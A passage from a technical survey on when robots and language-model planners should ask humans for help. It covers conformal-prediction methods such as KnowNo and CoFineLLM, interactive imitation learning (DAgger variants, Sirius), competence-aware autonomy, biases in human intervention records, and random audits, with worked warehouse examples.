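The theorems require several more assumptions. The most important is local generalization, which means that an action the mentor chose in one situation must be nearly as safe as the right action in a similar one. The mentor must also follow a fixed policy and always answer. The system is guaranteed only to do nearly as well as the mentor, so the mentor need not be perfect, but a careless one makes the guarantee nearly worthless.

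*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to tasks in which actions change later situations and the system must also do the job well. The paper proves that the system can approach the mentor's average performance while asking less and less often, even if some errors are irreversible.

Plaut and colleagues also state that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. One reason is that the frequency of questions falls slowly. If n numbers describe a situation, the bound on the share of steps with a question after T steps is proportional to T^(−1/(2n+2)), leaving out constants and other factors. After a million steps, that term is about 3% for n = 1 but 53% for n = 10, and a camera image contains far more than ten numbers. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with existing data could considerably reduce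 the number of questions.

The algorithm also has to measure perfectly how much the current situation differs from earlier ones, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. Existing detectors, including the one Seligmann and colleagues tested on real robots, are far from perfect.

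## Calibrating the questions of a language-model planner

The cost rule works only if the robot's estimate of its own error is accurate, and language models often give high scores to wrong answers. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, doesn't need accurate scores. It uses cases with known answers to set a cut-off, so that the options scoring above it include the right one in a chosen share of new cases. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a system that applies this method to robots that plan with language models.

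KnowNo is mainly for ambiguous instructions. For example, a person might tell a kitchen robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter.

### From scores to a question

The language model reads the instruction and a description of the scene, then writes four different options for the next step. KnowNo adds a fifth, "an option not listed here", and gives all five back to the model as a multiple-choice question. Each option's score is the probability the model gives to its letter. Scoring letters is fairer than scoring whole sentences, because a long sentence is less probable than a short one even when the steps they describe are equally good.

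KnowNo keeps every option that reaches the cut-off. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, the robot asks a person to choose among them, and the person can stop the robot if none is right.

To find the cut-off, the designer collects cases like those the robot will meet and labels the correct option in each. Each case gets a nonconformity score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct option. A high score means the model did badly. With N cases and an error allowance of ε, the designer sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one in position

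(N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up

If that score is q, the robot keeps options with a probability of at least 1 − q.

With 99 cases and an allowance of 15%, the position is 100 × 0.85 = 85. Suppose the 85th smallest score is 0.80, so the cut-off is 0.20. An order arrives for "the blue bottle", and the bin holds a tall blue bottle, a small blue bottle and a clear one with a blue cap. The model gives them probabilities of 0.55, 0.25 and 0.15, with 0.05 for "not listed". Only the first two reach the cut-off, so the robot asks the operator which blue bottle the customer wants.

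The method works because, if the new case comes from the same source as the 99 recorded ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has an 85% chance of being among the 85 smallest. Whenever it is, the model gives the correct option a probability of at least 0.20, and the robot keeps that option. This holds even if the model's 0.55 doesn't mean a 55% chance of being right.

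A simpler method would add up the probabilities, starting with the highest, until the total passed 85%. It would keep three bottles in this example, and it would miss its target if the model's probabilities were wrong.

An unlucky set of recorded cases can leave the true rate below the target. Across many sets of 99 cases, the true rate would average 85%, with a standard deviation of about 3.6 percentage points. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and calibrated for an error rate of about 11%, to be 99% sure that the true error rate would be no more than 15%. Labelling the cases took them about an hour and a half for single decisions and four hours for tasks with several steps.

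### What KnowNo achieved on real robots

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on two real robots, using Google's PaLM 2 language model. An arm sorted toy food according to a person's partly hidden preferences, with a target success rate of 75% and 50 runs per method. A mobile robot worked in an office kitchen, with a target of 85%. The researchers tuned the simpler adding-up method in simulation to match KnowNo's rate of correct plans, so that the comparison would show which method needed more help.

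| Robot and method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | How often it asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting arm, KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting arm, adding up | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting arm, never asking | 41% | 38% | Never |
| Kitchen robot, KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of cases |
| Kitchen robot, adding up | 87% | 75% | 81% of cases |
| Kitchen robot, never asking | 62% | 51% | Never |

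KnowNo met both targets for correct plans and asked for help 14 percentage points less often than the simpler method, but the sorting arm still needed help at least once in 92% of its runs. At the kitchen robot's rate, the 20 warehouse robots would send about 800 questions an hour to an operator who can answer 120. They would probably ask less often than that, because the researchers deliberately chose ambiguous tasks and most warehouse orders presumably name one product.

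A weaker model makes the robot ask for help more often. Ren and colleagues repeated the kitchen test with GPT-3.5, without running the robot, and found that the model tended to favour options D and E whatever they contained. 87% of its plans were still correct, but the planner asked for help in 86% of cases. Today's much stronger models would probably need to ask less often, but these results don't show how much less.

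### What the guarantee covers

The 85% is an average over cases like those in the calibration set. Suppose 80% of orders are clear and 20% are vague. A planner that gets 95% of the clear orders right and 45% of the vague ones averages 85% and meets its target, but a customer who writes vague orders gets the wrong item more than half the time.

The average also counts all mistakes equally, so the same 15% allowance applies to socks and vases. A designer can calibrate fragile goods separately with a smaller allowance, but this takes more cases. An allowance of 2% requires at least 49 cases, because with fewer the formula gives a position past the end of the list. With exactly 49, the cut-off is the last value on the list, so one odd case can determine it.

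The guarantee also depends on the person answering correctly. If the robot asks in 67% of cases and the person chooses wrongly 5% of the time, about 3% of all cases can fail as a result, and the guaranteed 85% falls to about 82%.

The robot must also be able to carry out the chosen step. In the kitchen, 87% of the plans were correct, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks. KnowNo also assumes the scene description is accurate, so if the camera software misses the metal bowl, nothing prompts the planner to ask about it.

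When either of two cans of soda would do, KnowNo guarantees only that at least one of them remains among the options. If both remain, the robot asks anyway.

### Calibrating whole tasks

A task with several steps needs a different calculation. If the robot had an 85% chance of keeping the right option at each of five independent steps, it would keep the right option at all five only 44% of the time. But the steps aren't independent, because what the robot does at one step changes what it faces at the next.

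Ren and colleagues therefore treat a whole task as one case and score it by its worst step. If the model gives the correct options in a three-step task probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.7, the task's score is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. The designer finds the cut-off from these scores as before, and the robot applies it at every step. If the correct option reaches the cut-off at the worst step, it also does at every other step, so the 85% now applies to the whole plan.

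Long tasks have more chances of a bad step, which tends to lower the cut-off and let more options through. The robot then asks for help more often at every step, including the easy ones.

One way to reduce the planner's questions is to account for the cut-off when training the model. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) did this with Gemma 3, a small Google model that chose among six actions in a simulated grid of rooms and objects. Before training, the model was so often confidently wrong that the planner had to ask at every step. Ordinary training on 4,000 missions fixed most of this. CoFineLLM also added a penalty whenever a wrong action passed the cut-off along with the right one.

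| Target for correct missions | Steps with a question, ordinary training | Steps with a question, CoFineLLM | Correct missions, CoFineLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 97.0% |
| 90% | 7.2% | 4.4% | 97.6% |
| 95% | 12.7% | 9.7% | 98.7% |
| 96% | 14.4% | 13.3% | 99.0% |

The target is a minimum, and this planner was well above it at every setting. Raising the target from 85% to 96% led to 13 times as many questions and two more correct missions in every hundred. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad a failed mission would be, which conformal prediction doesn't take into account.

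The benefit of the special training also shrank as the target rose. At 96%, CoFineLLM asked almost as often as the planner with ordinary training.

### Teams of robots

Treating a team as one robot that takes several actions at once soon produces an unmanageable number of options. If each robot can choose among 28 actions, two robots have 784 combinations and 15 robots have about 5 × 10²¹.

In *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction*, Wang, He and Kantaros (2024) instead had the robots choose in turn. Each robot's language model is given the mission and the choices made so far, and scores only that robot's 28 actions, for a total of 420 scores per time step with 15 robots. The calibration treats all the robots' choices over the whole mission as one sequence and scores it by its worst choice, as in KnowNo. Because each robot has its own set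 of remaining options, the operator can see which robot needs help.

Before asking a person, the team can restart the time step with the robots in a different order. In one simulated mission, a robot could not choose between going to a water bottle and going to the fridge, although the bottle was inside the closed fridge. When another robot chose first, the fridge was the only option left. Reordering resolved two of the five cases the researchers tried.

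They argue that reordering preserves the guarantee because the order can vary in the calibration cases too. But those cases don't include repeated reordering until only one option is left, and this repetition gives a wrong option extra chances to be the one left. A designer who uses reordering should test its error rate separately.

The main test, which left out reordering, covered 110 simulated household missions, with teams of 1 to 15 robots and GPT-3.5 as the planner. With targets of 90% and 95%, the planner produced correct plans for 94.6% and 96.6% of missions, and referred 4.4% and 8.1% of the robots' choices to a human. With Llama 2, a smaller and weaker model, it referred 25% and 40%.

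A low rate of questions per choice can still mean frequent questions for the operator. If each of 15 robots has a 4.4% chance of asking at each time step, independently of the others, at least one asks in about half of the steps. In this system the robots finish planning before they move, so a slow answer delays the mission but doesn't leave a robot waiting halfway through it.

### Acting, asking or requesting a takeover

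KnowNo can ask which hole a block should go into, but not whether the robot can put it there. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) addresses this with uncertainty-aware policy steering, which calibrates the choice among movements the robot can produce.

The robot's control policy proposes ten sequences of movements. A world model, a network trained to predict what the cameras will see next, simulates the result of each. A vision-language model describes the results in words, such as "the robot inserts the block into the back right hole". Another model scores the different descriptions against the instruction, along with the option "none of the above". The robot's next move depends on which options reach the calibrated cut-off.

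| Options that remain | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| One sequence of movements | Carries it out |
| More than one option | Asks a question, then scores the options again |
| Only "none of the above" | Asks a person to take the controls |

When a person takes over, the system records the corrections and trains a small additional network on them. This training changes the movements the robot proposes, so the designer has to calibrate again.

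Yuan and colleagues also changed how the model scores the options. Suppose a user asks for the block to go into the hole on "my dominant-hand side", and all ten proposals use the right-hand hole. A model asked directly tends to choose the right-hand hole very confidently. In their method, the model first lists what the user might mean, estimates the probability of each meaning, and then scores the options under each one. If the model estimates a 30% chance that the user is left-handed, "none of the above" gets a score of about 0.3, because no proposal would suit a left-handed user. That score is above a cut-off of 0.20, so the robot asks the user. If the user turns out to be left-handed, only "none of the above" should remain, and the robot requests a takeover.

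This scoring worked better than having the model reason step by step first, which often made the robot ask for help in nearly every case. It also worked better when the model wrote its probabilities as numbers than when the researchers read them from the model's internal scores, as KnowNo does.

The calibration set had 80 cases, half of them ambiguous, and the test set had 40. The target was 85%. After training on corrections, a real robot putting a cup into one of two bins had a final success rate of 85%. The success rate was lower when the robot inserted a block into a hole and in a simulated task with a nut and a peg, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of predicting precise contact.

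With only 40 cases, a robot with a true success rate of 85% could easily score anywhere from about 74% to 96%. The real-robot tests also used instructions from the same list as the calibration, so they don't show how the system handles new wording. The simulated test used separate instructions.

Yuan and colleagues compared the human effort their method requires with that of two other ways of collecting corrections. In HG-DAgger, a person watches the robot and intervenes at will. In EnsembleDAgger, the robot asks for help when several versions of its policy disagree. The intervention rate is the number of steps in which a person intervened divided by the length of the run, averaged over all runs.

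| Task | Policy steering | HG-DAgger | EnsembleDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup into a bin | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Block into a hole | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| Simulated nut onto a peg | 0.058 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

These rates count a question as a single step, on the grounds that answering is easier than steering. This can greatly understate the time a question takes. In a 20-second run of 200 steps, a question adds 0.005 to the rate, even if the person takes five seconds, or 50 steps, to answer. If the robot asked one such question in half its runs, counting by time would raise its rate on the cup task from 0.06 to about 0.18, above both alternatives. But the count also favours HG-DAgger, because it leaves out the time a person spends watching. Yuan and colleagues have good evidence that their robot needs less steering, but not that it takes less of people's time.

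### When conditions change after calibration

The rank argument fails if new cases come from a different source than the recorded ones, as with Tuesday's delivery in unfamiliar shrink-wrap. The robot would keep using its old cut-off, but the designer would no longer know how often the right option would pass it.

Researchers who use conformal prediction on robots acknowledge that its guarantee may not hold when conditions change. *INSIGHT* (2025) tested it as a way for vision-language-action models to decide when to ask for help. Some tests used unseen objects or objects in new positions, and the paper treated those results as diagnostic because the guarantee no longer applied. Rahaman, Deshmukh and Hota (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, write that the safety guarantees of motion planners "collapse" when the surroundings change. They propose a robust form of conformal prediction, which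 leaves a margin for differences between the expected surroundings and the real ones. They tested it in simulation on movement among obstacles, not on language.

Wang and colleagues tested a language planner under changed conditions. They calibrated CoFineLLM in the grid with keys, balls, boxes and doors, then gave it 80 missions in a smaller grid with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars. It planned 98.1% of the missions correctly, against a target of 95%. The version with ordinary training planned 95.1% correctly, down from 98.7% before the change.

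This is mildly reassuring at best. Both planners had started almost four percentage points above the target, and the one with ordinary training lost nearly all of that margin, so a planner that had only just met its target could have fallen below it. The new missions may also have been easier, since the planner with ordinary training completed 59% of them without asking any questions, compared with 41% before.

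Both the model and the surroundings can change. Engineers often quantize a model, which means storing its weights with fewer digits to save memory. They may also adjust its temperature, which controls how evenly its probabilities are spread. Halving the temperature squares each probability and then rescales the results to add up to 1. In the order for the blue bottle, this has the following effect:

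| Option | Probability at calibration | Probability at half the temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Tall blue bottle | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Small blue bottle | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Clear bottle with a blue cap | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Not listed | 0.05 | 0.01 |

With the old cut-off of 0.20, only the tall bottle remains. The robot now picks it up without asking, although the order is as ambiguous as before.

Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, measured this effect with eight small language models. They didn't use robots, but their multiple-choice questions resemble the ones KnowNo gives its planner. In one comparison, on difficult exam questions, they always tested with heavy quantization and a low temperature. When they calibrated with the same settings, the remaining options included the right answer 90.2% of the time, against a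 target of 90%. When they calibrated with other settings, the average fell to 63.9%, and the worst combination gave 50.8%. The effect varied a lot between models and sets of questions, and some mismatches raised the rate above the target, so a designer can't predict the size of the effect from the change in settings.

One remedy is to calibrate separately for every combination of settings the planner might use, then apply the most cautious cut-off. This preserves the guarantee for each combination but keeps more options, so a robot would ask more questions. Fixing the settings and recalibrating after any change takes less work. If the planner still proposes the same options, the designer can reuse the old labels and only has to compute new scores. A new model will probably propose different options, so someone has to label the cases again.

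## Learning when to ask from records of human interventions

Someone has to label the calibration cases, which took hours for KnowNo. A working robot produces some labels as a by-product, because a person who takes over marks a moment when they thought the robot was about to fail. A designer can use these interventions to set a threshold or train a predictor of failure. The rest of the record is harder to interpret, because a run without an intervention may have gone well, or nobody may have been watching.

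### What to record

In the warehouse, a useful record of each pick would include the following.

| Entry | Example | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| What the robot observed | Pictures, gripper position, suction pressure | A predictor has nothing to learn from |
| What the robot did | The grip it chose and its estimate of the risk | Nobody can tell a bad plan from a difficult bin |
| Time and form of the intervention | Stop at 14:03:07, then 12 seconds of manual control | An emergency stop counts the same as a small correction |
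| Whether the robot had asked | No | Failures the robot noticed look like ones it missed |
| Who was watching, and why | Operator B, after hearing a noise | Silence looks like approval |
| Outcome | The packer received the right item, undamaged | Missed failures stay hidden |
| Software version | Version 12 | Old faults count against new software |

Research systems often record less. *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) describes Sirius, a system in which a robot arm learns from a person's corrections while it works. For each step, Sirius stores the robot's state, the action, a score for the task, and whether the action came from a demonstration, the robot or an intervention. It doesn't record who was watching. That was reasonable in the experiments, where one operator watched the robot all the time, but it wouldn't be in a warehouse where one operator looks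 after 20 robots.

### Learning a threshold from takeovers

Many methods for learning from interventions build on DAgger (2011), short for "dataset aggregation". A robot that only copies demonstrations has no examples of the situations its own mistakes lead to. DAgger lets the robot act, has an expert give the right action in the situations it reaches, and retrains the robot on all the expert's answers so far. At each step, the robot carries out either the expert's action or its own, chosen by a weighted coin toss.

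Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that this arrangement suits human experts badly, because a driver whose steering works only some of the time feels a lag and may start to overcorrect. In their human-gated version, the expert takes over when they see danger and keeps control until they hand it back. The robot learns only from the expert's actions during those takeovers.

HG-DAgger also learns a threshold. Several networks trained on the same task control the robot, and its "doubt" is how much their actions differ. The system records the doubt each time a human takes over and sets the threshold to the average of the last quarter of these records, because earlier ones come from less trained versions of the robot.

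Kelly and colleagues tested this on a simulated road with parked cars. The trained robot had about 0.6 collisions per kilometre when it started from situations below the threshold and 7.5 when it started from situations above it. The threshold was also close to the best value for distinguishing free road from obstacles in 40 random layouts. On a real car with simulated obstacles, HG-DAgger had no collisions and DAgger had one, but the researchers acknowledge that they had too little data for firm conclusions.

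They used the threshold to assess the finished robot and left using it to switch control for later work. Because the threshold is an average, a robot that asks only above it can miss many of the cases in which the expert took over. Suppose the last ten takeovers happened at doubts of 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8 and 14. The average is 6, and a robot that asked only above 6 would have asked in three of those ten cases. To cover nine of them, the threshold would have to be just under 3, which would also prompt more needless requests. The recorded values may also be too high, because doubt may rise in the time the expert takes to react.

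### Letting the robot start the intervention

HG-DAgger takes its measure of doubt from *EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018), which lets the robot act only if its doubt is below one limit and its action differs from the expert's by less than another. Otherwise the expert acts. In simulations, using only the limit on doubt worked better than using only the limit on difference, because a poorly trained robot sometimes agrees with the expert by chance in a dangerous situation.

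EnsembleDAgger is hard to use with people. A program played the expert in the simulations, and a person in that role would have to supply an action even while the robot was in control. *CubeDAgger* (2025), a successor, describes the same requirement. Menda and colleagues gave no method for choosing the two limits. They also acknowledge that their approach treats familiar situations as safe. A robot that has placed many glasses on a crowded shelf may still be likely to knock one over.

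*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) addresses both problems by combining novelty, measured by disagreement among networks, with risk. A separate network estimates the robot's chance of finishing the task from its current position, and a low chance means high risk. The robot asks a human to take over if either measure exceeds its threshold.

The designer sets a budget, and the thresholds are calculated from it. With a budget of 1% and 1,000 recorded moments, the system sets each threshold so that ten of those moments lie above it. It returns control to the robot when the risk falls below its median and the robot's action is close to the person's.

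In the simulated test of threading a ring over a cylinder, novelty prompted a takeover in 1.15% of steps and risk in 0.79%. Each was near the 1% budget, but together they came to almost 2%. A designer with a firm limit should therefore divide the budget between the two triggers. The budget also depends on past conditions, so a delivery in unfamiliar wrapping could push far more than 1% of moments over the threshold.

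| Method | Who starts a takeover | Successes alone after training, out of 100 | Takeovers per successful training run | Human actions per successful training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | Robot | 24 | 3.89 | 19.8 |
| LazyDAgger | Robot | 48 | 1.46 | 13.2 |
| HG-DAgger | Person | 57 | 1.49 | 20.3 |
| ThriftyDAgger | Robot | 73 | 0.88 | 43.6 |

ThriftyDAgger trained the best robot, but it used more than twice as many human actions as HG-DAgger. It had 0.61 fewer takeovers per run but 23.3 more human actions, so the fewer takeovers make up for the extra actions only if switching control to the person and back takes longer than about 38 actions. That comparison leaves out the time HG-DAgger's operator spends watching, which is probably the larger burden.

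Hoque and colleagues also had ten people each look after three simulated robots. With ThriftyDAgger, participants played a memory game between requests, and the robots completed 9.2 tasks on average. With HG-DAgger, participants watched the robots continuously and had no game to play, and the robots completed 5.1. The researchers suggest that watching several robots at once was difficult. If so, a record of human-gated interventions probably becomes less complete as each person looks after more robots.

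### Training a predictor of failure

Besides setting a single threshold, a record of human interventions can train a network to recognise the situations in which people step in. The labels need to be shifted earlier in time because people react late.

In the Sirius experiments, the operator took about two seconds to react, or roughly 15 robot actions. If the operator takes over at action 100, Sirius therefore labels actions 85 to 99 as "pre-intervention". Without this label, those actions would be treated as good behaviour, and a predictor would learn to recognise trouble only once the operator had already taken over.

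How far back from a takeover to start labeling the robot's actions as mistakes depends on the operator and the type of failure. Starting too close to the takeover counts some mistakes as good actions, and starting too far back counts some good actions as mistakes. A designer could check the starting point by replaying a sample of takeovers and asking operators to mark where the trouble began.

Liu and colleagues first used these labels to improve the robot's own actions. They ignored the pre-intervention actions in training and gave the human corrections half of the total weight. After three rounds of work and retraining, Sirius outperformed the other methods they tested on all four tasks, two of them on a real robot.

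Liu, Dass and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning*, then used the labels to train a monitor that asks for human attention. A person watches the whole first round, as in Sirius. They sorted the training data into three classes: failures (the moments just before a takeover), the person's corrections, and normal robot work. Corrections have their own class because they often happen in situations that look like failures, and separating the two made the monitor's predictions more accurate.

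Another network learns to predict how the scene will change after each action. While the robot works, this network simulates 200 possible futures, each ten steps long. The monitor alerts a human if those futures are too far from anything in the demonstrations. Otherwise, it averages the predicted chance of failure across the futures and counts the moment as risky if the average exceeds 0.6. It alerts the human when five of the last ten moments are risky, which filters out brief false alarms.

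The person then looks and may let the robot continue. After each round, the researchers retrain all the networks on the old and new data. A designer repeating this process should set aside whole runs for testing. Neighbouring moments from one run look almost identical, so splitting them between training and testing would make the predictor seem better than it is.

The researchers compared the monitor with ThriftyDAgger, keeping the number of interventions about equal. The table gives the success rates with human help in the third round.

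| Task | Sirius monitor | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated nut assembly | 100.0% | 88.1% |
| Simulated threading | 98.7% | 77.5% |
| Real coffee-pod packing | 92.5% | 57.5% |
| Real gear assembly | 82.9% | 70.0% |

The monitor did better on every task. But equal numbers of interventions don't mean equal human effort, since a person had watched the monitor's entire first round.

Liu and colleagues also compared the monitor's alarms with failures that people had labelled. They measured agreement as the number of moments marked by both, divided by the number marked by either, so 1 would be perfect agreement. The monitor scored 0.21 to 0.32, and ThriftyDAgger scored 0.04 to 0.20. An alarm can come slightly early and still be useful, which may explain why success rates were high despite the low agreement.

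### Learning a level of autonomy for each situation

Interventions can also show how much supervision a decision needs. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes robots that learn this from four kinds of feedback. When the robot asks before acting, the person approves or disapproves. When it acts under supervision, the person overrides it or gives no feedback. The robot can also hand the whole action to a person or work unsupervised. It estimates how likely each response is in each situation and plans for the lowest total cost, including the cost of human help.

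Suppose a warehouse robot is picking up socks, and a failed pick wastes ten minutes. Approving a pick takes the operator half a minute, watching one takes a minute, and doing one by hand takes two. The operator refuses or overrides exactly the picks that would fail, then does them by hand.

| Level of autonomy | Cost per pick if 10% would fail (minutes) | Cost per pick if 2% would fail (minutes) |
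|---|---|---|
| Operator does the pick | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Operator approves it first | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Operator watches it | 1.20 | 1.04 |
| Robot works alone | 1.00 | 0.20 |

The robot should ask for approval while 10% of its picks would fail, and work alone once the failure rate falls to 2%. It should never use the supervised level here, because watching a pick takes a person longer than approving one.

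The robot needs a person's permission before it tries a level of autonomy it isn't yet allowed to use. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy*, a 2020 follow-up, makes the same restriction part of the definition, so a plan can never include a forbidden level, however efficient it looks.

Basich and colleagues tested the approach in simulations of delivery robots and driving, and integrated it with a prototype autonomous vehicle. Their model counts silence as feedback only under supervision, when someone has to be present. This is safer than always counting it, but the person may still not be watching. Once the robot works alone, it gets no feedback, so a change in packaging could make it unreliable without lowering its estimate of its own ability.

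### What newer work adds

Apart from CubeDAgger, these methods date from 2023 or earlier. *ARMADA* (2025) describes several robots that detect their own failures and share human help. After two rounds of retraining, its intervention rate had fallen by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for Sirius. But ARMADA had more room to improve because it needed more interventions in the first round, partly because it rewinds the robot after a failure, so the larger drop doesn't show that it needed less help than Sirius at the end.

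In Yuan and colleagues' policy steering (2026), described earlier, the robot also learns from takeovers, but it asks a question when the problem is an unclear instruction. That way, a misunderstood instruction isn't recorded as a lack of skill.

These systems mainly improve how robots learn from the interventions they receive. But a falling intervention rate is still ambiguous, as is the running estimate of overrides in Banik and Hovakimyan's Flip-Team. The rate could fall because the robot has improved, because its detector misses more failures, or because people have stopped watching.

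### When nobody steps in

Suppose a robot would fail in 100 of 1,000 runs. The operator watches a random 30% of them and intervenes whenever the robot is about to fail, so the record contains about 30 interventions. If the designer counts all runs without an intervention as successes, the estimated failure rate is about 3% instead of 10%.

With an estimate of 3%, the robot would pick up every jar of sauce without asking, because 3% is below the cost rule's 4% threshold for jars.

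Dividing by the share of runs watched corrects the estimate:

3% ÷ 0.30 = 10%

This is the same as counting 30 interventions in the 300 watched runs. By chance, the estimate from 300 runs could easily be anywhere from about 7% to 13%.

The correction fixes the average, but about 70 failed runs are still labeled as successes. A predictor trained on this record would estimate a 15% risk for a pick whose true risk is 50%. It would still rank the picks correctly, because random watching reduces every estimate by the same factor. A budget like ThriftyDAgger's uses only the ranking, so it could still work. The cost rule needs the actual probabilities, which the designer can get by marking unwatched runs as "unknown" and training only on the others.

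### When people watch the runs they distrust

Operators rarely choose at random which robot to watch. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 runs involve unfamiliar wrapping, and the operator watches half of those but only a quarter of the rest.

| Type of run | Runs | Would fail | Watched | Interventions | Interventions divided by share watched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar wrapping | 200 | 80 | 100 | 40 | 80 |
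| Ordinary stock | 800 | 20 | 200 | 5 | 20 |
| All runs together | 1,000 | 100 | 300 | 45 | 150 |

The operator still watches 30% of all runs, but dividing the total number of interventions by 0.30 now gives 150 failures, or 15%. The estimate is too high because the operator was right about which runs were risky. If the operator distrusted the wrong runs, the estimate would be too low. For example, watching 20 runs with unfamiliar wrapping and 280 with ordinary stock would produce 15 interventions and an estimate of 5%.

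Correcting each type separately gives 80 and 20 failures, which add up to the right total. Statisticians call this inverse probability weighting, because each watched run is weighted by one divided by its chance of being watched. A run from a group with a 50% chance of being watched counts as two, and one from a group with a 25% chance counts as four.

This works only if the record contains whatever led the operator to watch a run. If the operator chose to watch picks that started with a wobble, but nobody recorded the wobbles, the watched runs of each type would still be riskier than the unwatched ones. It also fails for any type of run that nobody ever watches, because watched runs of other types can't represent it, however many there are.

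A robot-gated monitor can create that problem by itself. After the first round with the Sirius monitor, people watched only when it alerted them. Suppose 100 runs in the next round would fail and the monitor misses 30. If the labels come only from interventions, those 30 are recorded as normal work, and the retrained monitor may be even less likely to flag similar runs. Adding the final outcome to the labels would catch many of these cases. In the warehouse, the packer's scan can reveal a wrong item whether or not anyone watched the pick.

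### Needless interventions and differences between operators

People also step in when the robot would have succeeded, and miss some failures while they are watching. If s is the share of failures that prompt an intervention, n is the share of sound runs that prompt one, and f is the true failure rate, the intervention rate among watched runs is

i = s × f + n × (1 − f)

Solving for f gives

f = (i − n) / (s − n)

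Suppose the operator watches 300 randomly chosen runs, 30 of which would fail without help. The operator catches 24 of these (s = 0.8) and needlessly interrupts 27 of the other 270 (n = 0.1). The intervention rate is 51/300, or 17%. The formula gives (0.17 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10) = 0.10, which is the true failure rate.

It is hard to measure how many takeovers were needless, because a takeover prevents anyone from finding out whether the robot would have succeeded. With cheap, sturdy items such as socks, the designer could delay a random sample of the operator's takeovers and let the robot finish unless it endangers someone. The share of these attempts that succeed estimates the share of takeovers that were needless. For fragile items such as vases, it would be better to replay the situation in simulation, although a simulator may not accurately model how glass slips.

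The rates s and n also differ between people. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that each Sirius experiment had only one operator, whose skill, familiarity with the system and tolerance for risk could have biased the results. A robot trained on a nervous operator's record may ask for help too often for other operators. Averaging two operators' records doesn't necessarily help, because the result depends on who worked more shifts.

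A designer can have several operators judge the same recorded picks without seeing each other's answers. If one would stop 12% of them and another 4%, the difference comes from the operators. Comparing their ordinary shifts wouldn't show this, because one of them may work when the difficult deliveries arrive. When operators disagree about a pick, its outcome is a better label than either opinion.

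One person's judgement can also change. Zilberstein (2015) notes in *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems* that people improve with practice, sometimes quickly, and that they may make mistakes or fail to take over when asked. The designer should therefore repeat the comparison from time to time.

### Records from older software

Retraining changes which situations the robot can handle. Suppose version 11 of the warehouse software failed on 40% of shrink-wrapped boxes and version 12 fails on 5%. If the record contains 400 picks of these boxes by version 11 and 100 by version 12, the combined failure rate is 33%. A robot relying on that rate would keep asking about boxes it can now handle. If the operator answers by choosing the grip, the new entry doesn't show whether the robot could have managed alone.

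One remedy is to use only the most recent quarter of takeovers, as HG-DAgger does. *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (2024) describes another, which is to retrain the failure predictors along with the robot after every round. If old labels stay in the training data, the designer may also need to give them less weight.

Old corrections can remain useful for teaching the robot what to do. Liu and colleagues tested this by limiting Sirius's memory to 500 runs, although one simulated task had produced more than 3,000. Keeping the runs with the most intervention worked at least as well as keeping everything, while discarding the oldest runs first worked less well. After the robot improves, a person's way of freeing a jammed nut is still a good example, but the record that the robot fails in that situation may be out of date.

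The designer can run the new software on old pictures and compare its planned actions with the recorded ones. If version 12 would choose the same grip as version 11, the old label probably still applies. If it would choose a different grip, the designer should mark the outcome as unknown.

### Random audits

Random audits provide evidence that doesn't depend on where operators choose to look. Before each pick, the software decides at random whether someone will check it. The auditor later reviews the recording and the outcome without knowing whether the robot asked for help. Checking afterwards leaves the robot's behaviour unchanged, but for a fragile item such as a vase, the check should happen before the lift.

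Auditing 1% of the warehouse's 1,200 hourly picks means 12 audits. At 30 seconds each, they take six minutes an hour, and preferably someone other than the operator does them. Ten eight-hour shifts produce 960 audits. If 2% of picks fail, the audits will include about 19 failures, and the estimated failure rate will usually be between 1.1% and 2.9%. That is accurate enough to show that a record with a 0.6% failure rate is missing most of the failures, but not to detect a small change from one week to the next.

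The software can audit riskier picks more often, as long as it records each pick's chance of being audited. It might audit 20% of picks with unfamiliar wrapping and 0.5% of ordinary ones. Each audited pick would then count as 5 picks if the wrapping was unfamiliar, or 200 if it was ordinary. A single failure on an ordinary pick would add 200 to the estimated number of failures, so the designer needs many audits of ordinary picks before relying on the estimate.

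## Planning for a slow or missing answer

The rule for deciding when to ask counted two minutes for every question, which is right only if the operator answers promptly. After the shrink-wrap delivery, a new question could wait more than three hours for an answer. A robot that hands over a decision with no time limit waits for as long as the person takes. Meanwhile lorries leave and batteries run down, and a correct answer may come too late to help.

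### The first version of Electric Elves

Scerri and colleagues ran into this problem with Electric Elves, the office assistants described earlier. Each user had an agent called Friday, whose most frequent and most difficult decision was whether its user would reach a meeting on time. While Friday waited for the user's reply, the other attendees might already be in the room.

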